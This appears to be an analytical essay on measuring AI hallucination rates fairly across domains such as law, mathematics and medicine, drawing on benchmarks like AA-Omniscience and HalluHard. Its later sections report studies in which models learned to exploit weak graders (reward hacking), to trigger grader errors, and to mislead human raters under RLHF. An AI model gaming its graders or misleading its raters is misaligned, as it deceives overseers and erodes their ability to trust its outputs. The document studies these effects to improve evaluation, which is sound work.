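As an invented example, suppose a model answers questions in mathematics and law. Mathematicians mark the final answers, then mark the same work again for its full reasoning. Lawyers mark the conclusions, then mark the same answers again with the citations checked. They find these error rates:

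| Marking rule | Mathematics | Law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer or conclusion only | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Full reasoning or citations checked | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

A comparison of published error rates would probably show 5% for mathematics and 25% for law, because mathematics evaluators tend to check only the final answer, while legal evaluators often check citations. If both fields use the same kind of rule, the 20-point gap shrinks to 3 or 5 points.

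Most of the 20 points therefore come from the marking, but the exact split depends on which rule the evaluator holds fixed when comparing the domains:

$$20 = \underbrace{(8-5)}_{\text{domain}} + \underbrace{(25-8)}_{\text{marking}} = 3 + 17$$

$$20 = \underbrace{(25-20)}_{\text{domain}} + \underbrace{(20-5)}_{\text{marking}} = 5 + 15$$

The splits differ because the stricter rule adds 17 points in law and 15 in mathematics. Neither split is more correct, so it is better for evaluators to publish all four rates and let readers choose the row that fits their needs. Averaging the splits would represent a rule halfway between the two, which nobody uses.

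The gap in percentage points is larger under the stricter rule, but the ratio is smaller. Law's error rate is 1.25 times that of mathematics under that rule, compared with 1.6 times under the lenient one. The ranking could also depend on the rule. If full marking had found errors in 30% of the mathematical answers, law would have had the higher error rate under the lenient rule but the lower one under full marking.

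The two strict rules also have to set the same requirement. Proofs contain few citations, so the evaluator might require every important step to have either a valid argument or a source that supports it. Any theorem the model invokes in a proof would then have to exist and have its conditions met, and any case it cites in a legal memo would have to exist and support the claim. The evaluator would need about 1,100 answers in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting either the 3-point or the 5-point gap.

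None of the studies described so far graded law and mathematics in this way. Two benchmarks come closest, because each applies one grading rule to several domains.

### One marking rule for six domains

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent AI model tester Artificial Analysis, applies one marking rule to 6,000 factual questions. The questions cover six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

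GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised and filtered them. The models answered from memory, without web search, and their instructions told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A model grader used answer matching to mark each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

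$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 20 has a score of 20 (50 minus 30). When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the combined science domain. The result of comparing law with health could therefore depend on which model the evaluator picked.

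The published domain chart cannot show whether law is harder than health. Its colours rank scores only within each domain, so the top model is green whether it scored 40 or −10. Even with the raw scores, a reader could not compare law with mathematics, because mathematics shares a domain with science and engineering. Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the questions, about 100 per domain, with a margin of error of up to 10 points. They warn against using this public set for results by domain.

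Scores have risen quickly since then. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. For the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, 68%.

These figures come from different tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, corrected others, and added new ones. It now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 33 to 54 probably understates the progress. The current domain chart still colours scores within each domain.

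### Citations required in law, research and medicine

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, do report an error rate for each domain. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions:

- 250 legal questions, most of them from Magesh's test of research tools;
- 250 research questions that GPT-5-mini wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers;
- 250 medical questions that GPT-5-mini wrote from published clinical guidelines;
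- 200 coding questions in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

Each model answered an opening question and two follow-ups that another model wrote. Its instructions told it to cite a source for every factual claim. In law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues then used an automatic judge that works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation. The evaluators sample five from each answer.
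2. The judge searches the web for the cited source and reads its full text where it can, including PDFs.
3. Software picks out the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

A citation fails the first check if any detail is wrong, and it fails the second if the source supports only part of the claim. If the page does not load, the judge does not count the claim as a hallucination.

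Earlier judges of this kind read only the snippets that a search engine returns. Reading whole documents brought the new judge closer to human markers on whether a source supports a claim, from 81.8% agreement for an older method to 87.9%. The human checks gave these results:

| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, research | 93.5% | 92.5% |
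| Judge and the two people's consensus, research | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| Judge and one person, law | 94% | 86% |

The research check covered about 120 claims from 10 answers and took each person about 10 hours. The legal check covered 100 claims. Its annotator reviewed the judge's decisions instead of marking the claims independently, which may have raised the agreement between them. Fan and colleagues report no human check for medicine. A judge that mismarks 12% of claims could shift a domain's error rate by up to 12 percentage points.

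These are the results for some of the models, all from 2025:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

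Fan and colleagues tested 15 set-ups without web search, and all 15 did worse in medicine than in law, by 18 to 41 points. Separately published rates suggest the opposite order, with errors in 1.47% of sentences in clinical notes and, according to Stanford HAI, in at least one in six answers from legal research tools. The tasks explain much of the reversal, because the models Fan and colleagues tested had no transcript to work from and had to remember what a guideline says and cite it correctly.

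Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had nearly the same rate in all four domains, from 29% to 33%. A reader might conclude that differences between domains disappear once a model can look things up and every domain is measured under the same protocol.

### Missing references and unsupported claims

For research questions only, Fan and colleagues separate references that fail the first check from claims that the source does not support. Subtracting the first kind from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

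| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

(Fan and colleagues give higher figures for unsupported content, such as 83.9% for Opus without search, because they include nearly all the claims whose reference failed.)

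Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. It halved the other failures for Opus but barely changed them for GPT-5.2. With search, the two models would score almost the same, 6% and 7%, on a test that checked only whether references exist, but they are 23 points apart under the full rule.

The models' error rates may differ partly because they cite different kinds of source. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, which are easier to read and summarise correctly. Opus's low error rate could therefore reflect easier sources as well as greater care. A scientist who wanted the original papers might not find Opus's answers more useful.

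### A short-answer test of dependence on domain

Fan and colleagues also tested whether hallucination depends on the domain, using 350 short questions on arts, geography, history, research and science. Some were about obscure but real things, such as the size of a painting by a little-known artist, and others were about things that do not exist, such as an invented mountain.

Fan and colleagues found no clear dependence on domain, but whether the subject was real did matter. In arts and research, where they compared the two kinds of question directly, models often declined to answer about invented works but guessed about obscure real ones. They suggest that the training data contains a few traces of an obscure real work, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about an invented one.

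This is evidence that obscurity can matter more than the field. But each group had only 50 questions, so two domains could differ by almost 20 points through chance alone, and a moderate real difference would be easy to miss. The test also left out law and medicine.

### How far the uniform rates go

The narrow range of 29% to 33% comes from one model, Opus, with web search. GPT-5.2's rate with web search ranged from 16% in coding to 53% in research. Search lowered Opus's rate by 56 points in medicine and 12 in law but raised it by 3 in coding. There is no obvious reason why such different effects should leave every domain near 30%, so the similar rates may be partly a coincidence.

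Differences of a few points within that range mean little in either direction. When Fan and colleagues changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, GLM-4.7's legal error rate moved between 64.6% and 69.4% with no consistent trend. Opus's 4-point difference between law and coding is no larger than that.

A bigger problem is that the coding rate uses a different unit. Fan and colleagues count hallucinated claims in law, research and medicine, but in coding they count whole answers that contain at least one invented package, function or installation command. They sensibly avoided checking each function separately, because a program may define its own functions and a judge would wrongly report these as nonexistent.

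By the earlier conversion, if 29.2% of Opus's medical claims fail and failures are independent, 82% of its medical answers have at least one failure among their five sampled claims, compared with 29% of its coding answers. If a coding answer contains five things to check, its failure rate per item is about 7%, compared with 29% per medical claim. Errors cluster, so the real share of medical answers with a failure is probably below 82%, but it could be as low as the coding rate only if all five claims failed whenever one did. Opus therefore probably did much better per answer in coding than in medicine.

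The citation rule also didn't apply to coding answers, since programmers rarely cite sources for a function call. The common protocol therefore covers only three domains, and even in those it leaves out false claims that have no citation. If a model cites fewer sources in one domain, the protocol misses more of its errors there.

Conversation length also affects the comparison. In law, research and medicine, error rates rose from the first answer to the third, partly because models repeated their own bad references. In coding, they fell because the follow-up questions were narrower. Counting only first answers would therefore make coding look worse relative to the other domains, and longer conversations would probably make it look better.

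### Matching the difficulty of the questions

Neither benchmark matches difficulty across domains. Many of HalluHard's legal questions concern standard US law, which textbooks and websites discuss at length. Its medical questions come from individual guidelines, whose details may appear in few other places. A model answering from memory could do worse in medicine because its training data contained less about each question.

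Within coding, GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its Python answers, 62% of its Elixir answers and 63% of its Scala answers. Python is far more widely used, and Fan and colleagues suggest that Elixir and Scala are harder because models have been trained on less of them. The gap of more than 30 points between Python and the other two languages is close to GPT-5's 40-point gap between law and medicine.

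Averages in published research can hide the same thing. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) checked the bibliographic details that a model produced for papers in 20 research areas. The model was most accurate in areas with many highly cited papers, and the paper notes that an area's average mixes famous papers with obscure ones. The check covered only 100 references in total, so the ranking of the areas is very rough. The gap between AI and structural engineering in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* was also measured with a single check, and biomedical research (39.4%) and climate science (41.8%) fell in between.

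An evaluator can adjust for such differences by sorting the questions in each domain into difficulty groups and giving the groups the same weights everywhere. If $e_{d,k}$ is the error rate in domain $d$ for difficulty group $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that group, the adjusted rate is

$$E_d = \sum_k w_k\,e_{d,k}$$

Suppose a model fails 40% of obscure questions and 10% of well-known ones in both law and medicine. If 80% of the legal questions are obscure but only 20% of the medical ones are, its error rate is 34% in law and 16% in medicine. Weighting obscure and well-known questions equally makes both rates 25%.

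Deciding what counts as a difficult question is the hard part. The evaluator should not select questions by whether the models under test, or similar models, fail them, because this can hide a real difference between domains. Jackson and colleagues tried the AA-Omniscience questions on models from many developers to make sure that the final set was hard enough, so similar scores across its domains would be weak evidence that the domains are equally hard.

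A better measure comes from outside the models. Evaluators could count how often other sources cite a case, guideline or paper. Fan and colleagues did this when they chose half of their papers from those with 5 to 30 citations and half from those with more than 1,000. But 30 citations might make a paper obscure and a court decision fairly well known, so evaluators should compare each source with others in its field. They could also have professionals answer the questions, then choose legal and medical sets on which lawyers and physicians get the same share right. That works only if the two professions are equally good at the task under the same conditions. For example, a test from memory would be unfair to whichever profession relies more on looking things up.

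Matching also changes what the rate means. If lawyers actually ask models about more obscure things than physicians do, they will see more errors, and the matched rates will hide this. A hospital or law firm should look at the rates for its own mix of questions. Matched rates help readers who want to know whether something about the domain itself causes errors.

### When one rule suits one domain better

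A uniform rule can still penalise one domain more than another. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) used one automatic check across many fields to test whether the web addresses that models cited worked. In business, 5.4% of addresses failed the check, compared with 10.8% in healthcare and medicine. Models might invent more medical addresses, but according to the paper, medical pages also often move or disappear when guidelines change. Counting every dead link as an invention would therefore treat some moved or deleted pages as model errors.

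AA-Omniscience's grader accepts misspelled names and some rounded numbers, but it requires exact matches for section and version numbers. A model that answers "1.5" when the stored software version is "1.5.0" gets no credit. Such answers are common in law and software engineering but rare in history, so the same instructions are probably stricter in the first two fields. In most domains, Jackson and colleagues removed questions that depend on the details of one source, but they allowed legal questions about particular sections of a statute.

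HalluHard's rule about citation details probably biases the comparison against law in the same way. A full legal citation can include a volume, a court, a year and two page numbers, and the claim fails if any of them is wrong. A citation to a medical guideline may need only a title, a publisher and a date. Models without search still did better in law, so this bias cannot explain their results and may have made law's advantage look smaller than it was.

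Sometimes two tests from different domains happen to share a rule, which makes them a better pair to compare than the usual ones. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests legal documents that AI agents write from a case file. Artificial Analysis checks whether each document contradicts the file, misquotes it or adds facts about the case that are not in it, which is close to the rule Asgari and colleagues used for clinical notes. The check does not cover citations to cases or statutes, so IBTimes UK's example of an invented citation applies only to citations of the supplied files. It would be fairer to compare clinical notes with these documents than with Magesh's research answers, provided that the evaluator also adjusted for length and counted errors of the same severity.

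### A minimum procedure

An evaluator who wants to compare two domains can combine these checks in seven steps:

1. Decide whether the comparison is about what users experience or about the domains themselves. The first needs a sample of real requests, and the second needs questions matched for difficulty.
2. Collect the questions for both domains in the same way, without filtering them on any model's failures.
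3. Run the same model with the same tools, instructions, reasoning effort and number of turns. Reasoning effort alone moved GPT-5.2's legal error rate in HalluHard between 25.7% and 46.4%.
4. Mark every answer twice, once for its conclusion and once for its reasoning and sources, using the same written rules in both domains.
5. Have experts mark a random sample from each domain without seeing the grader's marks, and correct the rates for the grader's mistakes.
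6. Calculate the rates per claim and per answer, and keep declined questions as a separate count.
7. Publish all four rates from the crossed design with intervals. If the two rules rank the domains differently, say so and do not name a winner.

An evaluator with little money can use smaller samples, but the confidence intervals may then be too wide to detect a difference of a few points. Skipping the second marking is a poor way to save money, because the evaluator then can't tell whether a difference in error rates comes from the domains or from the grading rules.

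### A reporting checklist

The table below lists what a published comparison should include and applies the list to the two benchmarks:

| Item to report | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate for each domain on one scale | No, only relative scores | Yes |
| The source of the questions in each domain | Yes | Yes |
| The number of questions before and after filtering | Only after | No filtering on model failures reported |
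| A measure of difficulty that does not depend on models | No | For research only |
| Model settings and access to tools | Yes | Yes |
| The same unit in every domain | Yes | No, coding differs |
| The full text of the marking instructions | Yes | For law and coding |
| Agreement with human markers in each domain | No | For research and law only |
| The same answers marked by a lenient and a strict rule | No | For research only |
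| Intervals for the differences between domains | No | No |

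## Test whether weak oversight explains the remaining difference

Suppose an evaluator follows that procedure and still finds errors in 25% of legal answers and 20% of mathematical ones. Marking no longer explains the 5-point gap, but weak oversight is only one of the remaining explanations. Others could raise the legal error rate even if legal raters never made a mistake. The training data may cover standard mathematics better than the law of a particular state. The legal questions may be harder in a way that the matching missed. A legal answer may depend on a court judgment that the model cannot open, while a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. Developers may also have given models more practice in mathematics, as Wei's verifier's law suggests.

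### Change the feedback inside one domain

A better test stays in one domain and changes only the feedback. The evaluator makes two copies of a pre-trained model and trains both on the same legal questions for the same number of steps. Raters with ten minutes and no database score one copy's answers, while lawyers with an hour and a full database score the other's. Both copies then answer new legal questions, and lawyers who took no part in the training mark all the answers by the same rule, without knowing which copy wrote them. The copies have the same training data, questions and access to sources, so any difference in their error rates comes from the feedback or from chance.

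The result also shows how much of the gap weak oversight explains:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{E_{\text{law, weak}} - E_{\text{law, strong}}}{E_{\text{law, weak}} - E_{\text{maths}}}$$

If better feedback lowers the legal error rate from 25% to 22%, weak oversight explains 3 of the 5 points. This assumes that the weak feedback is about as poor as what developers use in law, and the strong feedback about as good as what they use in mathematics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, the evaluator needs about 3,100 answers from each copy, or fewer if both answer the same questions. The evaluator should also train several pairs of copies, because two runs with identical feedback can differ somewhat.

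An easier version of the test weakens oversight in mathematics instead. Evaluators know the right answers there, so they can add mistakes to the feedback and see whether the error rate rises to the level seen in law.

### Why comparing before and after training misleads

An evaluator might be tempted to skip the second training run and instead measure each domain's error rate before and after post-training, then compare the drops. If mathematics improved more, its feedback was presumably better. Each domain is compared with itself, so quirks in its grading should cancel out.

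Some of them do. For a grader with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the earlier formula gives a measured fall of

$$q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}} = (s+c-1)(e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}})$$

The constant part of the measured rate, $1-c$, drops out of the change in that rate, but the factor $s+c-1$ still scales it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on the constant dropping out when it follows two graders' scores through training, since a fixed bias in either grader only moves its whole curve up or down. In the earlier example, the factor was 0.5 for the final-answer check in mathematics and 0.85 for the strict citation check in law. A true fall of 10 points in both domains would be measured as 5 points in mathematics and 8.5 in law, and the legal feedback would wrongly seem to have worked better.

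Dividing each fall by its own factor solves this only if $s$ and $c$ stay the same during training, and they may not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistakes in automatic training feedback. In one of these, a grader without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If a model's true error rate fell from 40% to 30% while the grader's sensitivity fell from 68% to 17%, the measured rate would drop from 27% to 5% even with no false alarms, so a 10-point improvement would look like a 22-point one.

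Training can also change how often a model tries to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a Qwen model on factual questions. The ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered and a version trained for reasoning left 63, but both got about 17% right on the questions they both attempted. The reasoning version would probably give more right answers and more wrong ones, so whether it seemed to improve would depend on whether the rate was calculated over all questions or only those attempted. Tu and colleagues add that in some reports the trained model gets more attempts per question than the untrained one.

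A correctly measured improvement may not come from good feedback. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but the Qwen model may have seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest of more than half of them. If researchers had only compared accuracy before and after training with correct rewards, they would have attributed the whole improvement to the feedback, a mistake they could detect only by training again with different rewards.

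### Exact checks and learned preferences

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the domain of the training questions and the type of reward separately. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 questions each, using the same algorithm. The questions came from competition mathematics, a collection of web questions in many subjects, or open-ended conversations. The reward came either from a check against the stored answer or from a reward model without access to those answers.

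The first two result columns below restate accuracy as error rates on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The last gives the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, adjusted for length:

| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics errors | Programming errors | Conversation wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.4% | 41.5% | 4.3% |
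| Mathematics | Answer check | 20.2% | 17.1% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 21.2% | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| Web | Answer check | 22.4% | 15.8% | 35.1% |
| Web | Reward model | 21.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 20.8% | 17.7% | 61.2% |

The two mathematics runs test the weak-oversight explanation within one domain, because they used the same problems in the same order. Replacing the answer check with the reward model lowered accuracy on MATH500 by one point, or 5 problems out of 500. The difference was larger on OlympiadBench, a harder set, where accuracy was 38.7% before training, 41.3% with the answer check and 38.8% with the reward model. Conversation training, which used no answer checks, did about as well on MATH500 as either mathematics run. These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a model needs exact feedback to become accurate.

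They are weaker evidence against other versions, because a reward model is not necessarily a weak rater. Yin and colleagues suggest that their reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. They do not report how often it preferred a wrong solution to a right one, so readers cannot tell how weak the feedback was. The design also cannot measure errors in conversation, because there is no stored answer to check a conversation against. The conversation column shows wins instead.

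That column also depends heavily on the grader. The conversation-trained model's lead over the model trained on mathematics with an answer check was 31 points when Qwen2-72B judged the comparisons, but only 13 when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The ranking was the same with both graders.

Another experiment supports the rival explanation that practice matters. With the same reward model, increasing the number of training conversations from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the share of wins from 34.8% to 61.2%, but reduced mathematics errors only from 23.6% to 20.8%. The larger set also meant more training steps. Conversation therefore kept improving with more feedback of the same quality after mathematics had made most of its gains.

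### Weak and strong graders in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the ideal test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. The two runs in each domain used the same questions, rubrics and settings, but a different model applied the rubrics during training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains.

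Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader in medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weak grader was increasingly learning to write answers that the grader wrongly accepted.

They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in training. The model trained with weak feedback peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with strong feedback was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The domain, questions and marking were the same for both models, so this is direct evidence that weaker feedback can make a model worse at medicine.

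The best scores differ by a modest 2.3 points, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each condition. They did not measure how much results vary between identical runs.

Strong feedback did not solve the whole problem either. When the panel compared medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of questions over the answer from the model trained with strong feedback. The trained model's answers were more complete but scored 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and under 9% penalised mistakes or unwanted content. If a legal rubric mainly rewards coverage, a model could therefore learn to write long memos with more false statements even when the rater judges every criterion correctly, and replacing the rater would not fix that.

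The loss in overall quality, again on the seven-point scale, allows a rough comparison of the two domains:

| Domain | Loss with weak feedback | Loss with strong feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.26 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| Science | 1.65 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Weak feedback did about the same additional damage in both domains, even though the weak grader was less accurate in science. Medicine lost more than science with either grader, so something other than grader accuracy probably contributed to the difference between the domains.

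### Random mistakes and mistakes a model can exploit

The factor $s+c-1$ also affects training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training with a grader that makes random mistakes. In this model, the AI learns if the factor is above zero, more slowly as it approaches zero, and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments with programming tasks matched the predicted boundary at zero.

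Random grading mistakes during training can do little harm. In the programming runs of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score was 0.892 when the training grader failed 5% of right answers and passed 5% of wrong ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. Each setting had only one run.

Grading mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the grader passed any wrong answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a sound grader. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers the error.

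Legal raters' mistakes probably follow such patterns too, for example when raters approve memos because they are fluent. If so, adding random mistakes to mathematical feedback would understate the effect of weak oversight in law. A fairer test would copy both the kinds of mistakes legal raters make and how often they make them. The existing evidence is also narrow because most of the tasks were mathematical, and 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

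### Human raters and known answers

These experiments used programs or models as raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on reading and programming tasks with known answers, using rewards designed to resemble human judgement, and then gave raters three to ten minutes to check each answer. After training, the raters approved more answers although accuracy had barely changed, so an evaluator who relied on them would have reported progress. In programming, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 30% to 48%.

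Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate and misled the raters much less. Since the tasks were the same, this looked like good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the set-up. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

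This shows how easily experimenters can confuse weak oversight with poor access to sources. Without the story, the model could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both at once, so we cannot separate the two effects in their results. They repeated only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strong the evidence from these experiments is.

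### Blind spots shared by raters and graders

Even a well-designed test can miss an effect of weak oversight if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the training raters. As an invented example, suppose the two copies of the legal model make these errors:

| Share of answers | Copy with weak feedback | Copy with strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 8% | 8% |
| Well-disguised errors | 12% | 2% |
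| True error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Rate from a grader that misses disguised errors | 8% | 8% |

Weak feedback doubled the true error rate, but the grader finds no difference.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar effect when it trained a small model on medical questions with an automatic grader and a rubric. The model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on general criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The drop was smaller when the answers were scored by a judge from the same family as the training grader. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, this judge passed the trained model's answers while an unrelated judge failed them, up from about a quarter before training.

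A panel of different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If the errors of the three models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel were equally correlated, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

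Errors that judges share can also create false findings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that treating judges as independent produced a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper analysis did not. An evaluator could therefore conclude that weak feedback had done harm when there was too little evidence to tell. The best protection is to have experts who had no part in the training mark the answers with full access to sources.

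### Results that would favour each explanation

The table assumes such marking unless it says otherwise:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| More accurate feedback in law, in the same amount, removes most of the gap | Weak oversight |
| Copying legal raters' mistakes into mathematical feedback raises errors there to the legal level | Weak oversight |
| Graders who resemble the training raters find no gap, but independent experts do | Weak oversight, hidden by the grading |
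| The gap appears under the domains' own marking rules but not under a common one | Grading |
| The gap is just as large after pre-training, before raters have scored any answers | Training data or difficulty |
| The gap disappears when the questions are equally obscure | Training data |
| More feedback of the same accuracy closes the gap | Amount of practice |
| Giving the model the relevant sources closes the gap | Access to sources |

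Several of these explanations can be true at once, so an evaluator should report how many points each change removes from the gap. In HalluHard, for example, web search removed about two-thirds of the gap between law and medicine for GPT-5.2 and all of it for Claude Opus 4.5. Access to sources therefore seems to explain most of that difference, and weak oversight could explain at most part of the rest.
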